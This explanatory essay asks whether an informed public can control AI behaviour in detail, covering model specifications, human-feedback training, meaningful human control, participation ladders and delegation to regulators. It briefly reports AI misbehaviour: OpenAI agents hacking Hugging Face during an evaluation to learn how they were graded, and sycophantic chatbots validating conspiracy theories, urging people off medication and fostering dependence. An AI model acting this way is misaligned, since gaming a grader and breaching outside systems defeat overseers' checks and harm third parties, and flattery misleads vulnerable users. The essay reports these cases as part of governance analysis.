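# Can an informed public control in detail how advanced AI systems behave?

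## What detailed public control of AI would mean

Public control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the influence that ordinary people have over what AI systems do, through law, through the companies that build the systems, or through procedures for asking people what they want. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, answer questions, hold conversations and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. A few companies build the most capable ones, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their staff decide how a model should respond to a request for medical advice, a political argument or a declaration of love, and these decisions affect hundreds of millions of people.

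Few people object to the public having some say in how AI systems behave, but they disagree about how detailed that say can be. Some think well-informed people can control behaviour closely, one kind of situation at a time. Others want the public to set outer limits and delegate everything within them. Still others expect any kind of control to be lost as the systems become more capable and adapt to their users. All three views rely on terms that are less precise than they seem, starting with "the public".

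### The public, and what control adds to consultation

"The public" can mean the users of a product, the citizens of a country, or everybody whom the product affects, and these groups are not the same. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) separates control by individual users from control by developers, by non-users and by society at large. A man whose wife talks to a chatbot until three in the morning has a stake in how it behaves, even if he has no account himself. One country's decision can also affect people elsewhere. In February 2023 Replika, an app that offers an AI companion, dropped its erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost the feature too, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). The widest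 sense, everyone affected, fits the question best, though any procedure will usually have to draw its participants from one country or one customer base.

An informed public has had balanced information, and time to consider it, before it states a preference. Most opinion polls do not measure the preferences of such a public, because they question people without giving them either. A deliberative poll comes closer. The organisers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced material, let them discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again.

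Public control of AI means that if the public had wanted something different, the system would have behaved differently. Consultation is weaker, because a company can ask for people's opinions and then ignore them. OpenAI, for example, publishes its rules for model behaviour and invites comment. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits many changes since 2024 to public feedback. According to the same post, anyone at OpenAI may propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company's functions approves it. Outsiders can comment but don't vote on changes. Their comments may still have considerable influence, which experiments with public input have tried to measure, but OpenAI could disregard them without breaking its own procedures.

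### How developers set a model's behaviour

Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, repeatedly adjusting it to better predict the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, whether it is a physics lecture, a love letter or an insult, but it has no settled manner of its own.

Developers use human feedback to narrow down how a language model behaves. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score *r*. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually modelled as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores give even odds, and the higher-scoring answer is more likely to be preferred as the gap widens. The developer then adjusts the language model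 towards answers with high scores. The people comparing answers are typically paid raters or users of the product, so they are not a representative sample of any public, and they judge what pleases them at the moment of reading. If they like flattery, the model becomes more flattering. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

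The model specification is the developer's written account of how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of October 2025, every instruction carries one of five levels of authority:

- Root rules come only from the document itself and its detailed policies. Nobody can override them in use.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them, for instance by the user's age.
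- Developer instructions come from the business that builds a product on the model.
- User instructions come from the person typing. The document also contains defaults at this level and at the developer level, which hold until someone explicitly asks for something else.
- Guidelines are the weakest. Mere context can displace them: a user who asks for a realistic pirate has thereby lifted the guideline against swearing.

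OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The commentator thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

A business that deploys the model then adds its own instructions, which the model receives with the conversation and users typically do not see. The same model can serve as a curt refund clerk in one app and an affectionate companion in another. OpenAI gives these businesses broad latitude, reasoning that customers will leave businesses that restrict them too much.

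The user is the last to shape the system's behaviour, through requests in the conversation, standing custom instructions and, in some products, a memory of past conversations. This personalisation determines a growing share of behaviour. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October revision added a section on context and memory and removed most of the detailed rules on style, because OpenAI now thinks that style should follow each user's preferences. When a user asks for help comparing job offers, for example, the model may take into account a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned earlier, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. Some details that the common document used to set now depend on each user. This gives people more control as individuals but does not extend public control, which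 requires them to decide together.

### From coarse to fine

Decisions about AI vary in how detailed they are. The coarsest is whether a system may be built or deployed at all. For example, Italian authorities fined Replika's parent company 5 million euros in 2025, and the app remains banned in Italy, Harvard Gazette reports. A somewhat finer decision lets the system operate under legal conditions. A legislature might bar minors from companion apps or require operators to remind users at intervals that they are talking to software. Both count as coarse control because neither governs what the chatbot says to an adult who uses it lawfully.

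Detailed control begins with a model's default behaviour, which is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage exclusive attachment to the chatbot. Clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

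Behaviour in a single conversation is at the far end of the scale. In one worked example in the 2025 specification, a user admits to developing romantic feelings for the chatbot and asks whether that is okay. OpenAI accepts a warm reply saying that such feelings are fine if they do not damage the user's relationships or cause withdrawal from the rest of life. It marks the reply as a violation if the chatbot says it feels the same way and claims to see the user as other people never could.

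Detailed control means deciding how a whole class of conversations should go; nobody proposes that the public rule on them one at a time. More precise control requires people to answer more questions. A ban requires only one, but guidance as detailed as the romantic-feelings example requires a great many, and each must be concrete enough for two readers to agree whether a given reply passes.

### Five links between a preference and a machine

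At any grain, a public preference has to travel some distance before it makes a difference:

1. People form a preference.
2. Some procedure combines their preferences into a rule.
3. Those in charge adopt the rule.
4. The rule changes the system.
5. The system keeps to the rule as it grows more capable and adapts to its users.

Control fails if any one of the five links fails. If, for illustration, each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

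Suppose a public wants chatbots not to encourage emotional dependence. Hardly anybody will tell a pollster that chatbots *should* encourage it, but the preference becomes harder to form as people learn more. Harvard Gazette cites polling in which 27 percent of Americans use chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who studies AI companions, thinks attachment to an AI is no problem in itself and can make people more resilient. In *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, Jones (2026) interviewed a trucking manager who credits his ChatGPT companion with a better diet, less debt and more patience with his girlfriend. On the other side, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that linked at least seven suicides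 in 2025 to extended ChatGPT conversations, with the caution that these associations do not establish cause. Someone who knows all this must still decide whether "encourage" covers a chatbot remembering a birthday, saying that it missed the user, or pleading when the user wants to log off.

People will answer differently, so public control needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many preferences into one decision. Majority vote gives every vote equal weight, even though a person with no interest in companions loses little under a strict rule and a person who considers herself married to one loses a great deal (Jones interviewed such a woman as well). A compromise might let adults opt in to a more affectionate mode, which would satisfy many users but alarm anyone who thinks the users most at risk are the most likely to opt in.

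In this example, adoption has partly happened. The October 2025 specification contained a root-level rule headed "Respect real-world ties", which forbade any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The level matters as much as the wording, because neither a companion-app business nor a lonely user can switch off a root-level rule, whereas a user's history of wanting the opposite would have overridden a guideline. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records a further revision, in August 2026, that clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. A public that wanted such a rule therefore got something close to it, but OpenAI made the decision, and the match does not show that the public's wish produced the rule.

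Whether a written rule changes how a system behaves depends on engineering, and the result is uncertain. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company's admission that current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 text. OpenAI had earlier explained that such gaps arise because training lags behind revisions of the document, sometimes accidentally teaches behaviour that contradicts it, and cannot cover every situation models meet in use. It also explained that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, attributes model behaviour to explicit design decisions and to how these generalise, whether as intended or not. There has still been progress on dependence. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 cut sycophancy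 by more than two-thirds from its predecessor's level. That is the company's own figure, but Digital Trends also cites a finding by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence.

The rule then has to keep working over time. A chatbot that has a year of one person's confidences in memory is in a different situation from the same chatbot in a short test, and OpenAI lists long conversations among the areas where its improvements are still unproven. Each new model also has to be trained and checked again, which becomes harder if the systems become more capable than the people checking them. Users' preferences can also work against the rule. According to Jones, OpenAI noticed how much people liked the warmth of an older model, GPT-4o, and built some of it into the newer ones. The same person may, as a citizen, want chatbots to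 keep their distance but, as a customer, prefer a warmer one when using it late at night.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers worked on a related problem before chatbots became common. From 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 argued that weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves must stay under "meaningful human control". A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is present and causes the weapon to fire, but few would call that control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

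They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, in the sense that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. They took this counterfactual sense of "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Good results therefore don't prove that a system is tracking the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but was found to be responding to the snow behind the wolves, so it would have reported a husky in snow as a wolf.

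The same test separates public control from lucky agreement. A company might curb emotional dependence because the public wants it to, or because it is being sued; Digital Trends puts the number of lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o at 13 or more. Its chatbots could improve equally in both cases, but only in the first would they change again if an informed public changed its mind. (Courts are public institutions too, so the line is not perfectly clean.)

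The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one has both kinds of understanding. A companion app could fail this condition in the same way if the engineers at the model's developer knew how it behaves in month-long conversations but considered the app their customer's responsibility, while the app's owner accepted responsibility for a product he did not understand.

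Both conditions can hold without any public control. The definition requires that the reasons be human and relevant, but it doesn't specify whose reasons they must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. By the same logic, executives who deliberately build a chatbot to make people dependent have it under meaningful human control too. Requiring public control takes a further argument that the public's reasons are the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make that argument briefly for automated cars, which they say should obey the traffic rules that society has set through a public authority and may disregard a driver's private interpretation of them. A root-level rule about dependence has the same structure, but it was set by a company rather than a public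 authority.

In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou (2019) considered the engineering and law of control fairly well understood. They thought the real difficulty was the political will to hold builders and owners accountable, and that point remains sound. Their confidence that designers can readily keep a learning system within expected parameters is now harder to justify, given what OpenAI concedes about training and given that, as CNA notes, one of the company's autonomous agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

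### Capability, use and the timing of control

Two measures indicate how capable and how widely used these systems are in late 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that point. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends. "Interactive" now also means more than taking turns in a conversation, since a system may remember its user from one month to the next, or work as an AI agent, using tools to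 carry out many steps without a human approving each one.

Growth this fast worsens a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want ethical aims to shape a technology during the design phase, while they can still make a difference. This addresses the difficulty of changing a technology late, but not the difficulty of foreseeing its harms. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues observe that the undesirable effects of systems that run with little supervision may become visible only in hindsight.

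A small version of this has already happened with companion chatbots. De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after two updates: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023, and OpenAI's launch in August 2025 of GPT-5, which users found colder. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Among the posts that expressed a loss of attachment, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health. People who post on such forums are probably heavier users than most, and the researchers counted words rather than diagnosing anyone. Still, the direction is what Collingridge would have predicted, since by the time regulators and companies knew enough about attachment to act on it, the changes they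 made hurt some of the people they meant to protect.

Software is easier to correct than the roads and power stations of 1980, and Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct. A specification is especially easy to change. OpenAI published new editions of its specification in October 2025, August 2026 and October 2026. Retraining a model is harder than editing a document, and undoing a person's year-long attachment to a model may be harder still.

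## The view that the public can steer AI behaviour in detail

The most hopeful answer is that an informed public can decide how AI systems should behave in particular kinds of situation, and that many of the tools for this already exist. The Collective Intelligence Project is among the most active advocates of this view. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the research organisation to bring public input into AI development. In Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*, Siddarth says that technologists leave people out of decisions partly because they assume people don't understand AI, and partly because they think involving them is impossible. She responds that every consultation her organisation runs produces thoughtful answers.

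### Rules that lay people can write

The argument starts from the fact that language models learn some of their behaviour from rules in ordinary language, whereas programmers once had to spell out in code what software should do. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic developed, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and further training rewards answers that fit them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents this method as a direct way to steer a model and as easier for the public to understand than earlier methods. The organisation tried it with principles from about 1,000 Americans.

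Developers also already train AI systems on lay people's comparisons of answers. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Democratic AI is Possible* that standard methods treat these judgements as if one person had made them all. On this view, non-experts are steering AI systems today, though nobody chose them to represent anyone.

Ovadya and colleagues agree with their critics that non-experts should not make technical decisions. But they argue that many decisions about AI, including which data to collect and what goals to set, depend heavily on values, and that citizens' assemblies have dealt with similarly complex problems when given teaching and expert advice. Suppose a group has to decide whether a chatbot may discuss stopping a medicine with a patient who has not asked a doctor. Its members must weigh the patient's freedom against the risk, which they can do without understanding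 machine learning.

The public would still need to know what each possible rule would do to the model. A strict rule might make it refuse harmless questions about side effects, and a loose one might fail in long conversations. Experts would have to explain these effects, and even developers cannot always predict how a rule will turn out in training. The reply therefore works better for choosing aims than for choosing the exact wording that would achieve them.

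### Decisions throughout development

The public might decide more than the rules a finished model follows. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify points at which people outside the company could have a say, starting with whether anyone should build the system. They expect that most of the people affected will not be experts, and would need either time to learn and deliberate or representatives with technical knowledge, such as campaign groups or regulators. The table shows how the public and these representatives could divide the work at each point, and fills in some details that the paper leaves open.

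| Decision | What lay people could decide | Where they need experts or intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the system for a given use | Whether the use is acceptable, and on what conditions | Turning "safe enough" into a measurable threshold |
| Which data to collect | Which kinds of material to include or exclude, and in what proportions | Sorting and filtering the data |
| How to label the data | Many of the labels, and whose judgement should count | Labels that require specialist knowledge |
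| Which model design to use | How much energy use or opacity is tolerable | The design itself and its technical settings |
| What to train the model towards | How to trade accuracy against safety, fairness and cost | Expressing that choice mathematically |
| How to fine-tune it | Which principles it should follow, and which of two answers is better | Running the training and checking its effects |
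| Whether to release it | Whether the results satisfy the conditions set at the start | Carrying out and explaining the tests |
| How it behaves in use | Which sources it should draw on, and which principle wins in a conflict | Applying those choices to live requests |

The first and seventh rows are related. Bachmann and colleagues want people to agree on binding thresholds before development begins, so that a company cannot finish a product and then argue about what counts as good enough. They suggest a median-based method for setting numerical thresholds. If five groups would accept error rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40 percent, the median is 3 percent, and the last group cannot raise it by asking for 90 percent instead of 40.

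The public's role is weakest in the choice of model design. Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers can easily disregard public opinion there by citing technical requirements. One remedy they offer is to let people rule out designs with unacceptable consequences, such as very high energy use, while engineers choose among the rest. In the last row, the difficulty is speed. Nobody can hold a vote while a user waits for a reply, so people have to agree on general principles in advance and the system has to apply them.

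Bachmann and colleagues offer a conceptual map that they have not tested on a real product. They also acknowledge that methods for getting meaningful preferences from non-experts on complex technical questions still need developing. The number of decisions is another difficulty, especially because they want a separate authorisation for each use of a general-purpose system. A company whose model runs in thousands of apps could not convene a citizens' assembly for each app.

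Ovadya and colleagues would limit the number of collective decisions by leaving most choices to individual users. They think collective decisions are most justified when a choice affects third parties, when those affected cannot easily opt out, and when the stakes are high enough to warrant the effort of consulting people. One of their examples is a major change to the behaviour of a model that many people depend on emotionally. Replika's users faced such a change in 2023.

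### Cheaper ways to listen

Consultation has traditionally been slow and expensive. Ovadya and colleagues sketch a hypothetical British assembly on AI persuasion in which 100 people deliberate for 60 hours each, a total of 6,000 hours before counting the experts' and facilitators' time. Advocates of detailed control expect AI to make consultation faster and cheaper. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Rose, who worked on public consultations at Meta and is now at IBM, points to platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh, which he thinks make it easier to take part and to find agreement across polarised groups.

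The Habermas Machine, a research system, goes further and writes the agreement. Each participant submits an opinion, one language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to select a statement, the participants criticise it, and the first model revises it. Ovadya and colleagues note that participants never talk to one another and that someone could skew the outcome by misstating their opinion. The system also gives participants no information about the subject. It therefore makes existing opinions easier to collect and combine, but does not reduce the time people need to learn about the subject.

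### A constitution with public authorship

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives a reason why people should write the rules, which is a separate question from whether they could. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), he argues that AI systems increasingly exercise authority over people, for example by deciding whose speech to amplify, and that this authority needs legitimacy, meaning a widespread belief that those who hold power exercise it rightfully. He finds two obstacles to legitimacy. The first is that people cannot follow how a model reaches its decisions. The second is that the model belongs to no political community, so its judgements do not come out of a shared public life. A company's published constitution helps with the first, because people can at least read and debate the principles, but it does little for the second, however good the principles are, because the company wrote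 them.

Abiri's remedy is a public AI constitution for each jurisdiction. He borrows the drafting procedure from scholars who recommend an "hourglass" for national constitutions, with wide participation at the beginning and end and a narrow middle:

1. Schools, workshops and public campaigns teach people about AI and what such a constitution would do.
2. People submit proposals and concerns through hearings and online consultations.
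3. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and stakeholder representatives drafts the text, largely out of public view so that its members can bargain and compromise.
4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, perhaps by referendum.

Developers would then have to train every model above a certain size or capability on the result. Abiri suggests enforcing this with fines, or with protection from liability for those who comply, and adds independent audits.

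A short list of principles does not control behaviour in detail, so Abiri proposes AI courts to supply the detail. Anyone who believed that a system had breached the constitution could bring a case, and the rulings would form a collection of precedents for training later models. For example, the principle of "fairness" gives more guidance on lending when paired with a ruling against a system that turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. Because constant retraining is impractical, such a ruling would mostly affect the next generation of models.

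Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and states two premises without proving them: that AI will transform power relationships and that constitutional training does what its developers claim. He also does not resolve how a small country could enforce its constitution on a global company, or whether American free-speech law would allow such a requirement.

He holds that legitimacy in this sense depends on whether citizens *believe* that the principles make decisions fairer, regardless of whether they do. This is another problem for anyone interested in control, because people could ratify and trust a constitution but be wrong about its effect on the machine. Rose's evidence has a similar limit. He reports that trust in Taiwan's government rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020, and credits new digital tools for participation together with changes in values and communication.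 But many other things changed in Taiwan in those six years, and even a real gain in trust would not show that people had more influence over policy.

### Raising problems after release

All these proposals place most public input before a model reaches its users. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this is not enough. Their first, practical reason is that developers cannot foresee all the ways people will use a system, and therefore cannot foresee all the ways it will fail. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem in advance, and it withdrew the update about a week later.

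Their second reason comes from political theory. Governments need the continuing consent of the governed, so citizens must be able to object to what a government does as well as help choose it. Dai and colleagues apply this to AI and conclude that people should be able to object together to a system already in use.

They propose a standing system that collects reports from anyone affected, looks for patterns in them over time, and triggers action when a pattern meets a set condition. The company, a business customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run it. They model it on the American database of adverse reactions to vaccines. A single report proves little, but an unusually high rate of one reaction prompts an investigation. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk fell mainly on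 younger men.

Combining the reports matters as much as collecting them. The US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint it receives to the company concerned, which has to respond, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation prompted by patterns in the complaint database. They suspect that the complaints about GPT-4o succeeded partly because likes and reposts on Twitter combined them, and because flattery makes for funny screenshots. At around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that they linked to long ChatGPT conversations. Those accounts remained individual stories, and Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI.

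Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. They also accept that reports may be biased or malicious, that many people won't bother to submit one, and that a company may ignore the results. Emotional dependence would be an especially hard case, because a user attached to a flattering chatbot is unlikely to complain about it. That is a good reason to take reports from friends and family too, as Dai and colleagues suggest. Even then, a developer would learn from complaints what people object to, but little about what they want instead.

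### Participation without power

A public can write principles and file reports for years without changing anything. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, described the problem in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the result. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, only imitate participation. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, "tokenism", because officials listen but keep the right to decide. Citizens gain real power only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

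Later critics call it "participation-washing" when an organisation uses public involvement to make its own decisions look shared. Bachmann and colleagues endorse the related criticism that people whose data trains AI systems typically receive no recognition, payment or meaningful influence. The Odyssean Institute, which wants more public input, complains in *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* that many institutions have called for it but very few have followed through.

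Ovadya and colleagues, who cite Arnstein among their inspirations, respond with a scale that makes the amount of power explicit. Their example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people:

- At level 0, the company writes the rules alone.
- At level 1, a public process informs the company, which decides when to hold it, what to ask and what to do with the answers.
- At level 2, the process produces finished rules. They take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria that it fixed beforehand.
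- At level 3, the rules are binding, with an exception only for what proves infeasible.
- At level 4, binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions, for instance whenever the company is about to deploy a new model.
- At level 5, the public also controls when and how such processes take place, within a system of checks and balances.

They place Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution at level 1. The experiment could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt them. The same people could have answered the same questions in all three cases, so the quality of a consultation is a poor guide to its power. OpenAI's practice of inviting comments on its specification would reach level 1 at most.

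Ovadya and colleagues warn that more power is not always better, because a binding decision from a poor process can do harm. They separately assess whether a process has representative and informed participants, whether it can withstand manipulation, and whether the public accepts it. A company may also choose different levels of power for different matters, or accept a binding decision for only two years.

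None of their real examples combines a representative public with binding power. Meta's Community Forums aim to represent the public but only inform the company, which puts them at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, reaches level 4 for those rulings, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

The scale can show when a company claims to share more power than it does, but it cannot make the company share any. Ovadya and colleagues appeal to companies' self-interest, arguing that democratic processes would be much cheaper for them than forced restructuring or a collapse in public trust. The Collective Intelligence Project does not want to rely on goodwill, and its *Roadmap to Democratic AI* sets the goal of changing incentives and building institutions that can "actually compel action based on the public interest".

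## The view that the public should set limits and delegate the detail

A more modest position is that the public should decide a few large questions about AI and leave the rest to others. Voters and their representatives would decide which uses to forbid, what a company must prove before it releases a model, and who pays when something goes wrong. Regulators and developers would work out details such as how a chatbot should talk to a grieving user. Supporters think the public would do this detailed work badly and gain little from doing it.

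### Lippmann and Dewey

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the classic case for this view in *The Phantom Public* (1925). He complained that democratic theory expects every citizen to have a sound opinion on every public question, and said he had never met anyone, president or professor, who came close. He therefore gave the public a smaller job. Insiders, who run a business or a government department, deal with the substance of a problem. The public are outsiders, who step in only when the insiders cannot settle a dispute, and can then do little more than back one side. Lippmann thought that outsiders could not judge the merits of a dispute, but could judge whether a party was following a fair and settled rule or doing as it liked. Two signs are whether the party will submit its case to open inquiry and whether the rule includes a way to change it.

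On this view, a citizen can ask whether a company has published its rules, whether it lets outsiders check that it follows them, and how she could get them changed. She doesn't need to know details such as which training method reduces flattery.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but rejected his remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he compared the citizen to someone wearing a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Dewey argued that experts who govern without hearing from the public lose touch with its needs and become a class with interests of their own. He expected citizens to judge how the experts' findings bore on their common concerns, not to do the research themselves, and he thought better public discussion would improve their judgement.

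ChatGPT's users were like Dewey's shoe wearer when they complained about GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI's staff decided how to fix it, and few users would have wanted that job. A supporter of delegation can therefore accept Dewey's point and give users a way to complain. But nobody can tell from a complaint about flattery how much warmth to leave in, and a follower of Dewey would want users to have a say in that too.

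### The case against deciding details in public

One reason to delegate is the amount of work. The assembly that Ovadya and colleagues sketched would take 6,000 hours. If a model specification raised 200 questions of similar difficulty, holding a separate assembly for each would take 1.2 million hours. Giving each assembly ten questions would cut the total to 120,000 hours but leave each participant only six hours per question. Some questions would also come up again whenever the developer revised the document. Ovadya and colleagues would reserve collective decisions for the choices that matter most, which concedes much of the case for delegation.

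Detailed public rules can also blur responsibility. A company has to answer for harm caused by a rule it wrote, but if a citizens' assembly wrote the rule, the company can claim that it followed instructions, and the assembly will already have disbanded.

Another argument is that the model may be the wrong thing to control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. In *at a glance*, a list of their main essays, they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A polite email asking for an invoice number may be routine bookkeeping or the start of a fraud, and the model that drafts it often lacks the context to distinguish them. Banks and email providers have more of this context, so rules for them may prevent more fraud than adding another line to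 the specification.

This argument is weaker for emotional dependence, where the conversation itself may cause the harm. Coarse control also isn't always less restrictive for people who disagree with the majority. In Replika's case, a more detailed rule might have protected children without affecting the adult subscribers.

### AI as a normal technology

Delegation takes time, because legislators have to notice a problem, pass a law and give a regulator the means to enforce it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-known reason to think there will be enough time. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

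*AI as Normal Technology* expects slow change because it treats inventing a method, turning it into useful products and spreading those products through society as separate stages. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, uses programming as an example. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use such products to make simple apps, and much later people may adapt so fully that software becomes extremely personalised. As Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, explains the argument, a company cannot speed up the later stages by buying more chips, because they depend on people and organisations changing how they work. A hospital can buy a diagnostic model in an afternoon, but it still has to retrain its staff and find out who is liable for a missed tumour.

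Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. A program that could plan a bank transfer cannot make one until somebody connects it to an account, and the bank can limit the sums or require a second signature. According to Aalborg University, which teaches their essay in a course on AI governance, they conclude that AI's effects will be gradual, over decades, and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control. Jotwell also infers from the essay that safety laws aimed now at catastrophic harm from far more capable systems would probably address the wrong problems.

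The argument fits hospitals and banks better than companion chatbots. A lonely person can download a chatbot tonight, and no staff have to be retrained first. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that opening an app is a shallow kind of adoption. But some users are already deeply attached to their chatbots, and no organisation had to change how it works for that to happen.

The claim about control became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation graded them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they think known methods would have prevented the attack. But they say that controlling AI agents is still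 an unsolved problem and will take sustained investment as the agents improve. They want research into better controls, usable tools based on existing controls, and changes inside companies so that staff use them. They also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how companies govern themselves to slow their habit of moving fast and breaking things.

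They call themselves "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace. This claim is more conditional than the one in Aalborg University's summary, because it depends on institutions doing something new soon. It still supports coarse control, since a legislature can make a company liable for its agents without deciding how the agents should work. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) draws on the history of environmental alarms to reach a similar view. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than either side supposes. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, so their essay is better evidence about how people argue over risk than about how agents behave.

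### How societies control medicines

People who favour delegation can point to industries where it already works. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the best current analogy for AI is "cars, airplanes, or drugs". He would model the regulator on the American aviation authority, but chatbots are more like medicines in that both act directly on a person and affect different people differently.

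Voters influence drug regulation through broad laws, passed before experts settle details such as the safe dose of a blood thinner. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required manufacturers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The table compares the division of labour that followed with a possible equivalent for companion chatbots.

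| Who decides | With a medicine | With a companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The public | How much risk it will tolerate, and for what benefit | How much risk of dependence it will tolerate, and for whom |
| The legislature | What kind of evidence a manufacturer must produce | What a developer must show before release |
| The regulator | Whether the evidence for this drug is good enough, and what the label must warn of | Whether this model's test results are good enough |
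| The doctor | Whether this patient should take it, and how much | Nobody, in most cases |
| The patient or user | Whether to accept the treatment | Whether to start, and when to stop |

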